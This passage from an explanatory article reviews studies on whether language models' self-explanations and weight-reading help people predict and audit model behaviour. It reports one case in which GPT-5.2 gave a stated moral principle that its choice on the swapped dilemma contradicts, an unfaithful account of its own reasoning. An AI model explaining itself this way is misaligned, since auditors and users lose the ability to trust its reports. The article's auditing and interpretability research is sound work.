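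Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 altered cases. Most were yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each altered case differed from the original in one or two facts. Five other language models predicted the new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

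(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points.

However, other models' explanations helped almost as much. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (Google's Gemma and Gemini counted as separate families). For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model may therefore have information about itself that other models lack, but about nine tenths of the gain didn't depend on it. Much of the gain may come from a sensible account of the case that any capable model could write.

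Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men. A preference for saving women would explain both choices, but the stated principle explains only the first. The average gain was only 6% on such moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes predictions.

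The benefit also depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, explanations from GPT-4 and two other models raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Readers could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. Human readers also improved.

### Explaining mistakes in real conversations

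In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results with behaviour that nobody had planted. They built an automated system that searches a model's answers, mostly to real users' requests, for something unexpected. It then edits the request, collects new answers and measures what changed.

When asked to explain a program that contained a function for picking random numbers, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them that way. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 contained the mistake. Each investigation costs roughly $1 to $2.

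The researchers then asked a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Giving it any of three tools that describe a model's internal activity, one of them based on sparse autoencoders, didn't improve its predictions over the conversation alone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit either. Descriptions from one of the tools usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, they stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

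Karvonen and colleagues also used their system's findings to train models. Training them to explain their own behaviour gave mixed results, but training them only to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour worked better. The improvement carried over to kinds of requests not in the training data.

These findings don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, who tested models' own explanations on ordinary tables and didn't use the strongest available predictors. The January study suggests that explanations mainly help weaker readers by giving them information that a strong reader can work out from the question and answer. Surprising behaviour matters more to an auditor, and none of the three tools made it easier to predict.

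### Reading the weights directly

A language model that could read weights wouldn't need anyone to write a description first. In November 2026, Ahmed tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could do this (*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, 2026). He gave it all the weights of small image classifiers as plain text and asked what the networks did. Claude had no calculator and couldn't run the networks.

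Some of Claude's calculations were impressive. For example, it worked out from stored statistics that one network had stopped training after three updates. These statistics start at 1 and can shrink by a tenth at each update, so values near 0.729, which is 0.9³, suggest three updates.

Claude was much less reliable about what the networks were for. Several were trained on CIFAR-10, a popular collection of photographs of vehicles and animals in ten categories. Claude recognised the collection and, in two runs, named all ten outputs correctly. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly found that these four outputs belonged together but took them for animals, which normally occupy those positions. It misidentified every pair of categories it interpreted.

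Another network sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude concluded, with 70% confidence, that the network sorted photographs of animals. Claude had found a real link between a feature that responds to green and one of the outputs, but it called that output "frog" when the output stood for trees. As with the biographies of dentists, the reader filled the gaps with what it already knew.

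Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. He also describes others' more positive results. Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify the game a small network played from its weights, though the prompt explained what each input represented. In another project, language models trained to read weights simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, with ordinary code doing part of the arithmetic. Machines may become able to read small networks, but a correct answer about a famous dataset is weak evidence that they can.

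### What a person has to trust instead

A person can use a language model to ask questions, in ordinary words, about descriptions they would never have time to finish reading. The defence lawyer could get an answer in seconds about a model with thousands of rules. The lawyer would then have to trust that the printed rules are the ones the model uses, which was not true of HingeEBM, and that the answer comes from those rules rather than from the language model's general knowledge.

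A second language model can't fully settle these doubts, because language models may share the same mistaken assumptions. For example, some simulators made the same mistakes as the classifier without seeing any explanation. An auditor who relied on one of them could have taken the agreement as a sign that the classifier was right.

Testers can measure a reader's reliability by giving it models whose workings they already know and then changing something, as Ahmed did with the order of the outputs. People's trust in the reader then rests on its test results, as it would with an AI system that reads a ten-terabyte manual. A reader that has proved reliable on many known models could still be useful on a new one.

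A person can also check individual answers. If a machine reader's answer is that the names "max" and "min" caused a mistake, anyone with access to the model can rename them and see whether the mistake disappears. This requires no trust in the reader, but the person could have made the same change without a description. The reader helps by suggesting which of many possible changes to try. A defendant who can't run the secret model would have to trust the reader's answer, as would an auditor asking how a system would behave in a situation that no test can reproduce.
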